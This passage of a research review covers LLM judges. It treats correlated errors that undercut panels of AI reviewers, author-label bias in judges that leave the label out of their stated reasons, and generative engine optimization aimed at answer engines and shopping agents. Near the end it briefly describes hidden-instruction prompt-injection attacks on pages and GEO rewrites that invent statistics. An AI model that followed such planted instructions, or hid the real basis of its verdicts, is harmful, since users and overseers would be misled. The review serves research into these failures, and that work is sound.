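As an intermediate case, suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot of 50 faults. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950 faults, or 5.3%, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a given one of these is 0.053³, so on average about 0.14 of the 950 get through. In total, about 50 faults, or 5%, get through, which is 50 times as many as with independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would never bring the total below 50.

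In this example, the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.47, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation alone doesn't determine how many faults get through. If the faults instead ranged gradually from easy to hard, about 36 of the 1,000 could get through at the same correlation, which is still far more than one.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI code review. Without a separate specification, a model reviewing a related model's code has to infer what the program should do from the code itself, so it may make the same mistake.

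### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard, with more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

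Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also tended to share more of their remaining mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 14 points more often than two average models did, and on the second, 5 points more often.

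A baseline of random picking underestimates how often independent models would agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how the researcher assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions are compared. This is a good reason not to attribute all the agreement to shared training. The cause of the agreement matters less to someone who relies on several models to catch faults, since a fault that all of them miss gets through either way.

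Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, then

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained little of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

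Adding judges barely helps, because the formula levels off at 1 ÷ *r*, which is about 2.6 votes here. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges on similar tasks provided only about two effective votes by this measure.

Choosing judges from different families also helps less than one might expect. Kohli's panel had only two pairs of models from the same family, and errors within those pairs were only slightly more correlated than errors between unrelated models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found a larger difference in correlation, while *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a small one on mathematics and science problems.

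| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. The correlation across different models was 0.59, which is higher than the 0.47 in the reviewer example, so three reviewers from three different companies could plausibly do as badly as those in the example.

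### When a shared error looks like favoritism

Kim and colleagues also used one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. This method compared only the chosen options, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. It still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. A wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake, and related models made the same mistakes more often. An apparent preference for models from the same family can therefore arise without favoritism.

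Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with judges that did read the answers. They measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option.

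Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this was legitimate, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

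Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, a term for recruiters' preference for candidates who resemble them. But shared errors could explain much of the result and part of the same-family lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. A researcher could separate affinity bias from shared errors by comparing only answers that contain the same mistake, as Roytburg and colleagues did for self-preference.

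Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, people may come to rely more on AI reviewers while those reviewers become less independent of one another.

### The cost of diversity

A more varied group of models often includes weaker ones, which can make its decisions worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they simulated a job market with real résumés. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly selected models.

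Diversity needn't reduce accuracy, however. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the removed judges mostly duplicated others. But the researchers chose the replacements using the correct answers, which someone reviewing new material wouldn't have. *LLMs as a Jury* found a larger benefit when it held the members' average accuracy constant. On competition mathematics problems, panels of three different models were 16.7 points more accurate than panels that sampled one model three times.

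The value of a weaker model also depends on how the group reaches a decision. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give. A security review can instead stop a change whenever any reviewer objects. Under that rule, adding even a weak reviewer can't cause a fault to get through.

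The three reviewers with the shared blind spot let through 50 of 1,000 faults. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot leaves the number at 50, even if it misses only 10% of faults overall. A weaker reviewer that misses 40% of faults, independently of the others, reduces it to 20. If the weaker reviewer shares the blind spot for half of the 50 faults and misses 40% of the rest, 35 get through. Adding the weaker reviewer also produces more false alarms. If it objects to 15% of sound changes, someone has to look into 150 needless objections for every 1,000 such changes.

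## What happens when the reader is told who wrote the text

In most of the experiments described so far, models saw only the texts. In practice, they often also get information about the author. A scientific paper carries its authors' names, for example, and a pull request shows which account submitted it. In most experiments, telling models which text an AI wrote weakens their preference for machine-written text. If they chose such text because they favor AI authors, this information should strengthen the preference.

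### One pair of texts, three conditions

To separate the effect of a label from the effect of the writing, a researcher can have judges choose between the same two texts under three conditions. Some judges see no labels and others see true ones. For the rest, the researcher swaps the labels, so that the machine's text appears to be a person's work and the person's text an AI's. Then

label effect = machine text's win share with swapped labels − its win share with true labels

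If models choose the machine text 35% of the time with true labels and 60% of the time with swapped labels, the label effect is 25 percentage points in favor of whichever text is labeled human. The condition without labels shows which text the models prefer when they aren't told who wrote it. Because swapping changes both labels at once, this difference combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human one.

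Haverals and Martin (2026) used this design in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, the latest version of their study of Queneau's *Exercises in Style*. They took 30 of the book's styles, including a sonnet, Cockney dialect and science fiction, from Barbara Wright's English translation. GPT-4 rewrote the book's opening version of the anecdote in each style, following a one-line instruction. Thirteen models and 556 people chose which of the two versions better matched the style. The original labels credited one version to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. The models also repeated the task with two plainer pairs of labels.

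| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, named authors | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Models, named authors | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |

The percentages are the share of comparisons that GPT-4 won. Labeling the texts with their authors' names affected models two and a half times as much as people, and each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average.

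Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about 6 percentage points less often than people did, a small negative AI–AI bias. The models' strong preference for machine-written product listings did not appear here, perhaps because Queneau's text was better written than most human-written listings.

The effect in the repeats was a third smaller than the original with neutral labels and more than 40% smaller when the label praised the AI, though Haverals and Martin describe it as comparable in size. Almost all of the change came in the true-label condition, where GPT-4's version did about 10 points better once Queneau's name was gone. Part of the original effect was therefore probably a reaction to a famous author, but the rest remained even when the label praised the AI. The comparison with people is also less certain than it appears from the original figures, because people saw only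 the labels with names.

The effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions that all 14 had written, and the label effect was 25.8 points. Swapping the labels changed which text a model chose in about a third of the comparisons.

### The reasons models give

The models in both experiments also explained their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. They chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 90% of the time when it was labeled as human work. Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang" under the correct label and called it "more natural and less forced" under the false one.

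Judging dialect is partly a matter of taste, but anyone can check a lipogram, which must avoid a chosen letter, here "e". Wright's translation never uses it, and GPT-4's version uses it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with true labels and in 23 of 36 when the labels were swapped and it was presented as human. Among people, the swap reduced choices of GPT-4's version from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. The samples are small, but they suggest that a human label can lead a model to choose a text despite a plain error.

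None of this shows that models mention the label as a reason. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, looked for such mentions. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts, but each carried an invented label attributing it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. When the first story in each pair had the human label and the second had the language-model label, GPT-4o chose the first 78% of the time. With the labels reversed, that fell to 62%, a shift of 16 points. Gemini's shift was 22 points.

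Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank experts above humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The evidence is strongest for ranking humans above language models. They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on the forum answers, and never directly against the human label. The expert label shifted verdicts by 18 percentage points against an unknown source, compared with 7 for the human label. The language model label had an advantage of only 4 or 5 points over an unknown source, but it appeared in every test, which suggests that judges don't treat AI authorship as the worst possible origin.

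*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. For stories, the human label's advantage over the language-model label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Yet the judges mentioned the source label in no more than 2% of their explanations, and the two judges in the 2025 study never mentioned it.

Judges can mention labels. Qwen3 referred to the author's education in 76% of its explanations for the forum answers when the label gave that instead of the source. The prompt asked for a brief reason why one response was better, so an explanation that omits the source isn't necessarily deceptive. Someone who checked only the explanations would still miss the source label's effect.

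Labeling one author as educated and the other as uneducated shifted Qwen3's choices between stories by 74 points, more than the source label did. Gender labels had almost no effect on any judge. Models' penalty for AI authorship may be part of a broader tendency to treat human authorship, education and a recent date as signs of quality.

### Where the label matters less

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that people reacted to labels more strongly than models did, unlike in the literary experiment. They had 505 people and three models rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written, and 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written. The ratings from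 GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference between any two labels.

These models are newer than most of those that judged the Queneau texts, and judging whether an argument is sound depends less on taste than judging literary style. They also rated one comment at a time, whereas a small preference can more easily decide the outcome when a model must choose between two similar texts. Any of these differences could explain why their judgments were steadier.

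Even a filename can affect newer models' scores, however. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of Popov's unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The filename was either plain or named a supposed source: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey or Chen. The main comparison was between the three AI names and the average of the plain filename and Sergey. The AI names lowered the scores GPT gave by 0.09 points and those Gemini gave by 0.20, but raised those Claude gave by 0.12.

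Claude therefore seems to favor AI authors, but the direction depends on the comparison. Popov's published results allow a calculation of each label's effect relative to the plain filename:

| Judge | AI names (average) | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Claude scored files with any named source higher than files with none, with little difference between people and AI. The increase was the same for AI names and for Sergey. GPT and Gemini scored files attributed to people higher than files attributed to AI.

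Four texts are also too few to show how a judge behaves in general, however many times it scores them. In a second study, Popov used 90 texts written by the three models. All three judges now scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. This difference is about 1% of the scale, much smaller than the effects on choices between stories.

The effect also varied with the text and how the judge received it. When the prompt included the filename and the text of an exam answer in economics, the name "Claude" raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small exploratory run with an uploaded file, the same name lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49.

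### "Your own" and "another language model"

An AI label can also raise a score if it attributes the work to the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues) tested this with material that no model had written. Each of ten models picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Each selection carried a label attributing it to either the judge or another language model, and half of the labels were false.

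The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label than with the "another language model" label. All ten judges shifted in this direction, and the selection's true source had no detectable effect. Compared with earlier scores without labels, eight judges raised their scores for "own" selections, and eight lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. How much each change contributed to the gap is less certain than the gap itself, because no neutral label was included to show whether adding *any* label changes the scores.

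Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Labeling a text with a model's brand name may affect the model's scores less than calling the text "your own". In Popov's second study, Gemini scored its own texts 0.16 points higher when the filename contained "Gemini" than when it contained a rival's name. The difference was 0.02 points for GPT and too small to detect for Claude.

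These results suggest that judges favor work they believe is their own, but not AI work in general, since most marked down work attributed to "another language model". The study had no human label, so it can't show whether judges would have rated a person's work higher still. It also didn't test claims of shared identity in conversation, where the other party may want something.

### When style and label pull in opposite directions

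*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of authorship and labels in one experiment. Forty people without medical backgrounds rated their trust in answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and experts checked that the two sets were comparable in length, format and relevance. Each answer appeared with a human label for some readers and an AI label for others. The table shows their average trust on a five-point scale.

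| Author of the answer | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Under either label, people trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', by 0.22 to 0.25 points. The AI label reduced trust in both sets of answers, by 0.11 to 0.14 points. With true labels, GPT-4o's answers therefore kept about half of their advantage (3.78 against 3.67). Eight LLM judges also gave higher scores to GPT-4o's answers and lower scores to any answer labeled as AI-generated. The same judge can therefore prefer machine-written text and penalize the AI label. GPT-4o's answers may have been better, though, so their advantage may not come from style alone.

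That makes "in-group bias", the psychological term for favoring one's own group, a poor description of the preference for machine-written text when authorship is hidden. A judge with that bias should favor a text more once it knows an AI wrote it, but judges in the health experiment favored it less. A simpler explanation is that they respond well to something in machine-written text and badly to being told that a machine wrote it.

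This argument is incomplete because none of these studies labeled the product listings, for which Laurito and colleagues found the largest bias. An explicit label may also trigger an attitude that a model doesn't apply when it infers authorship from style. People sometimes still act on a prejudice that they reject when the subject is raised explicitly. Labeling the product listings would at least show whether the AI penalty applies to them too.

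### Whether models are repeating human attitudes

Haverals and Martin think that models learned the penalty from people. The models' training text may often mention AI authorship alongside criticism, and preference training may then reward them for deferring to human judgment. Sun and colleagues also suggest, cautiously, that training on human preferences passes people's reliance on labels to models. If so, the penalty may reveal little about how a model treats an author it recognizes as an AI without being told.

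The direction of the effect fits this explanation, since both people and models marked down literature and health advice labeled as AI-written. The details fit less well. Swapping the labels on the Cockney texts moved models by 67 points and people by 12, and on the lipogram the two groups moved in opposite directions. When Nahar and colleagues tested fallacies, a human label had a large effect on people but no clear effect on models. These mismatches rule out the possibility that models closely copy human behavior, but the opinions people publish about AI could be harsher than the judgments they make in an experiment.

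GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest label effect of the 13 models in the literary experiment. It was trained mostly on text that predates ChatGPT, so complaints about chatbot prose are unlikely to be the main cause. The cause could be older ideas about machines and creativity, or an older model may follow any cue in its prompt more readily.

Changing the task would easily test whether models are repeating human attitudes or deferring to humans in general. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people trusted algorithms more than other people to make objective forecasts. If models repeat human attitudes, an AI label should raise their ratings of a forecast and lower their ratings of a poem. If they defer to humans in general, the label should lower both. Comparing a model before and after preference training would help to show whether the penalty comes from that training or from the text the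 model first learned from.

The most direct test would train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that passages praising AI writing in one copy's data would be replaced with criticism in the other's. If labeling a text as AI-written then affected the two copies' judgments differently, this would show that such passages can cause the penalty. Researchers could also have both copies choose between human-written and machine-written product listings without labels. If both chose the machine-written ones equally often, the praise or criticism in their training data would not explain their preference for machine prose.

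## Writing for language-model readers and shopping agents

Online listings seldom state whether a person or a model wrote them. A seller who writes listings with a chatbot therefore usually avoids the penalty for AI authorship and may still benefit from models' preference for AI-generated text. Some sellers and publishers now write for model readers, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). A "generative engine", or answer engine, is a search system that reads web pages and writes an answer from them, as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews do.

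### From a query to a choice

Suppose someone asks an answer engine for the best electric kettle under $50. The engine first decides whether to search the web, and it may split the request into several simpler searches. A retrieval system finds matching pages, and another model may reorder them. The engine then puts the top few pages into the prompt of a language model, which compares the kettles and writes a recommendation, usually with links. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes roughly these stages, most of which a website's owner can't observe.

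A seller's wording has little influence on whether the engine searches, but it can matter at every later stage. A page is easier to retrieve if it uses the shopper's terms, and dense retrievers often rank machine rewrites above human originals. Once the page is in the prompt, the model can more easily include a self-contained fact, such as a boiling time, in its answer. When the model compares similar kettles, the sellers' claims and style can determine which one it chooses.

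A shopping agent follows much the same steps inside a store. The seller writes the description and often sets the price, while the store decides the order of the products and which ones get badges.

A page has to pass both retrieval and selection:

chance of recommendation = chance of retrieval × chance of selection once retrieved

Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve. This loss can outweigh a gain in recommendations. Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 50% of relevant queries and recommends it in 20% of those cases, or 10% overall. If a rewrite raises the recommendation rate to 30% but lowers the retrieval rate to 30%, the overall rate falls to 9%. Most experiments supply the pages directly, so they measure only selection. None of the techniques in Martinez's review had an effect on retrieval that was stable over time and across platforms.

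### Generative engine optimization

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then changed one of the five pages using each of nine methods in turn and compared the answers. The methods included simplifying the language, improving its fluency, and adding statistics or quotations.

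One of their measures credits a page for each sentence that cites it, with less credit for later sentences:

credit for a sentence = number of words × exp(−position ÷ number of sentences)

In a ten-sentence answer, each word counts for 0.90 in the first sentence and 0.37 in the last. Martinez reports the results as shares totaling 100% across the five pages, with an unmodified page averaging 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and improving fluency to 24.7%.

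The increase from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and the main source of the often-repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez points out that the figure doesn't mean 40% more visitors or a 40% better chance of retrieval, because all five pages were already in the prompt.

A language model made all of these changes, so models' general preference for machine-written text may explain part of the gain. But machine rewriting alone wasn't enough to raise a page's share, which fell to 17.7% when the model stuffed the page with keywords from the query.

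In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) learned the engines' preferences from their answers instead of guessing which changes would help. For each query, an engine wrote an answer from five pages, and the researchers picked the pages that contributed the most and the least to it. They prompted a language model to explain the difference between the two pages, then to condense the explanation into short insights. The model merged the insights from thousands of queries into a set of rules and removed any that were vague or unreliable.

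Many of the rules would also suit a human reader, such as covering all the main aspects of a topic. The rules for research questions include explaining causes and mechanisms, while those for shopping queries favor step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations.

To compare engines, Wu and colleagues labeled each rule with keywords and calculated

overlap = keywords in both sets ÷ keywords in either set

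For example, if two engines' rules contained 19 different keywords in total and shared 15 of them, the overlap would be 79%. Gemini's and GPT's rules overlapped by that much, and Claude's overlapped with each of theirs by 84%. The rules for shopping queries overlapped much less with those for two collections of general queries, at 35% and 40%. The subject of the query therefore affected the rules more than the choice of engine did.

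The engines may be less similar than these overlaps suggest. A keyword as broad as "comprehensive" could cover different preferences, and a model asked to explain why one page did better might give the same generic writing advice for every engine.

The rewriting tests are stronger evidence. When a model rewrote pages to follow Gemini's rules, the pages' share of the words in Gemini's answers to research questions rose from 20% to 43%. The best method from Aggarwal and colleagues reached 28%. Gemini's rules also helped pages in GPT's and Claude's answers, though each engine's own rules worked better.

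These results mostly agree with Żatuchin's finding that the engines share preferences, so one text can work for several engines, though tailoring it to each adds some benefit.

Wu and colleagues also report that the rewrites preserved the quality of the engines' answers. Most of their measures support this, but one measure of how faithful Claude's answers were to their sources fell from 97% to 85% on research questions.

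### What convinces a model reader

A page can supply much of an answer without determining its conclusion. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which pages determine the conclusion. They collected controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs that supported each answer. A model read one paragraph from each side and had to answer using only those two. A paragraph won if the model's answer agreed with it.

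Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a paragraph less likely to win. Adding an opening sentence stating the question the paragraph was about made it substantially more likely to win, although this added no evidence. They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that matter to people.

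This can be true even though Aggarwal and colleagues found that quotations and citations help a page. They measured how much of an answer cites a page, whereas Wan and colleagues measured which side the answer takes. An engine could quote a page's statistics at length and still give an answer that contradicts the page's conclusion.

Later research supports the importance of relevance. Martinez names relevance to the topic and position in the prompt as the two most reproducible influences on whether engines use a page. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a study by Bajemon and Rochet in which a page's general scores were only weakly related to citation order, while its relevance to the particular query was much more informative. Neither result shows whether current models still neglect credibility. Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, and newer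 ones may weigh sources more carefully.

### Shopping agents in a mock store

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues built a mock store that showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot and bought one product. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the listings, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges at random, so they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

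They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has an attractiveness score *U* that adds up the effects of its features:

probability of choosing a product = exp(*U*) ÷ sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products

The table shows the results for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
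|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The same scores show how much more a seller could charge without losing sales. If a feature adds *b* to the score, and the score falls by *s* for each unit increase in the logarithm of price, then

price increase the feature offsets = exp(*b* ÷ *s*) − 1

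For Claude, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 and *s* is 1.623, so the badge offsets a 92% price increase. Moving from the bottom row to the top offsets roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. A store that controls the layout and badges can therefore considerably influence what agents buy.

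Rewritten descriptions had a smaller and less reliable effect. In each category, a model acting for one seller received the page, the product's features and every product's market share. It then rewrote the product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The rewrites added an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Market share showed no statistically significant change in three-quarters of the product-buyer combinations. In the rest, it rose by 9 to 24 points.

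These gains don't show that machine prose itself attracts buyers, because no human copywriter had the same sales data. A person who knew which rival products were selling might have improved the listings just as much.

### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a listing is worth. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, with a claim added to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the price increase for headphones.

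| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the best-selling product every time and the scarce one 95% of the time, so the two claims look almost equally strong when prices don't differ. Claude favored products with an expert recommendation at equal prices, so its small figures don't mean that it ignored the claims. It was so sensitive to price that a small increase outweighed the recommendation.

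Relevance mattered here too. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9% to GPT-4o, while one from experts in the right field was worth about 22%. Wording had a smaller effect than the choice of claim. Twelve truthful rewrites of one description, all with the same facts and claims, were worth between 2.3% and 8.0%, though this test used only one pair of products.

Paying more for a best-selling product isn't necessarily a mistake, since its popularity may be a sign of quality. Buecheler and colleagues therefore treat their figures as measures of a seller's influence, without assuming that responding to it is irrational.

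### Rewritten pages on the live web

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GEO with commercial systems by publishing product pages for 80 fictional brands on a public website. Each brand had six products with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of the brand's base price. A program wrote one product's description and reviews from a template, and five GEO methods rewrote them for the other five products. ChatGPT (with GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok received links to each brand's six pages and ranked the products.

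The most successful method, CORE, adds text to a description and repeatedly revises it in response to a model's rankings. CORE's version came first for 76% of brands with ChatGPT, 68% with Grok and 66% with Gemini. Random rankings would have put it first for 17%. The template version came first for at most 10%.

A real seller shouldn't expect gains this large. The text these methods produced competed with template text instead of good human copy, and the methods also rewrote customer reviews, which a seller couldn't honestly do. CORE had also been tuned partly on ChatGPT's rankings of these products, although that doesn't explain its success with Gemini and Grok. Because the engines received the links directly, the results don't show whether they would have found the pages by searching.

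The rankings also changed with the conditions. With equal prices and the links in random order, Gemini put CORE's page first for 82.5% of brands. The figure was 24% when CORE's link was always last and 29% when it was always first. A simple preference for early or late links can't explain why both of these figures were so low, so something else probably differed between the runs.

The engines shared a preference for CORE but agreed less about individual products. Grok and Gemini chose the same winner for 49% of brands, compared with about 47% expected by chance given how often each engine chose each method.

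Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions and reviews as text, had nearly the opposite preferences. It ranked the template version first for 45% of brands and gave CORE's version an average rank of 5.56 out of six, so the same text doesn't work equally well for every model. The experiment doesn't show why. Claude may discount text that is too obviously tuned to win, or it may prefer plain descriptions.

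### Clarity, persuasion and deception

All of these techniques, like outright attacks, work by changing what a model reads. Martinez argues that the line between optimization and manipulation should depend on whether the text is truthful, keeps its original meaning, discloses what it should and contains no hidden instructions. By that standard, wanting to rank higher is acceptable.

Clear writing, such as "boils a liter in three minutes" for a kettle, gives the reader true and useful information in an easy-to-use form. It can help the seller, the agent and the shopper at once. Persuasive writing can also be true, as when the kettle is a best seller, but it may give a minor fact more weight than the shopper would want.

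GEO can give the agent false evidence without anyone intending to lie. Statistics Addition, one of the methods that Kong and colleagues tested, asks a model for compelling statistics and allows hypothetical data. An automatic check flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions for numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". It flagged only 6 of the other 320 rewrites. The invented numbers didn't help much, since these versions came first for only 5% to 11% of brands.

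Hidden instructions are text on a page that tells the model what to do, often in a form that human visitors won't notice. They exploit a model's failure to separate the material it is reading from the user's commands, so they could work even on a model with no preference for machine prose. Wu and colleagues tested two such attacks, which raised a page's share of Gemini's answers from 20% to about 30% and made the answers slightly less clear and insightful. Rewriting a page to follow the learned rules raised its share more, to 43%.

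### The gate tax

If models choose machine-written text more often, people may have to pay for AI writing help to have a fair chance of being chosen. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax" and warn that it could widen the gap between people with and without access to the best models.

One reply is that the advantage disappears once everyone uses a model. Suppose five sellers offer equally good kettles, and a listing rewritten by a model is twice as attractive to shopping agents as an original one. If one seller rewrites its listing, its share of sales rises from 20% to 33%, and each of the others falls to 17%. If all five rewrite theirs, each returns to 20%.

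The reply is right about the advantage, but all five sellers now pay for rewriting and sell no more than before. A seller who then stops paying falls to 11%, less than the 17% that each unrewritten listing got when only one rival had rewritten. Buecheler and colleagues cite a related result for pages crafted to manipulate search assistants. Each seller had a reason to use such pages, but as more sellers used them, the assistants recommended every product less often.

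When every seller rewrites their text, the advantage disappears only if their methods are equally good. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, five of the six competing products had rewritten text, yet one method won most of the time. Laurito and colleagues' selectors chose GPT-4's product listings more often than GPT-3.5's, so sellers who can afford better models may keep an edge.

The fee may be small. Wu and colleagues trained a compact model that rewrites pages for less than 1% of the cost of their main system, though its pages gained less. Keeping up with model updates could cost more, because a seller may have to keep testing and rewriting. In the mock store, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales between products. People who already write well also lose something if they have to give up their own style to be chosen.

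Companies that sell models or optimization services gain from this. So might sellers who write poorly or in a second language, because a chatbot can cheaply hide that disadvantage. Lower-ranked websites may also benefit, at least at first. Martinez notes that in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, adding citations raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and lowered the first-ranked page's by 30%. Rewriting helps shoppers when it adds useful facts, but hurts them when it leads their agents to choose a worse product.

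### How platforms respond

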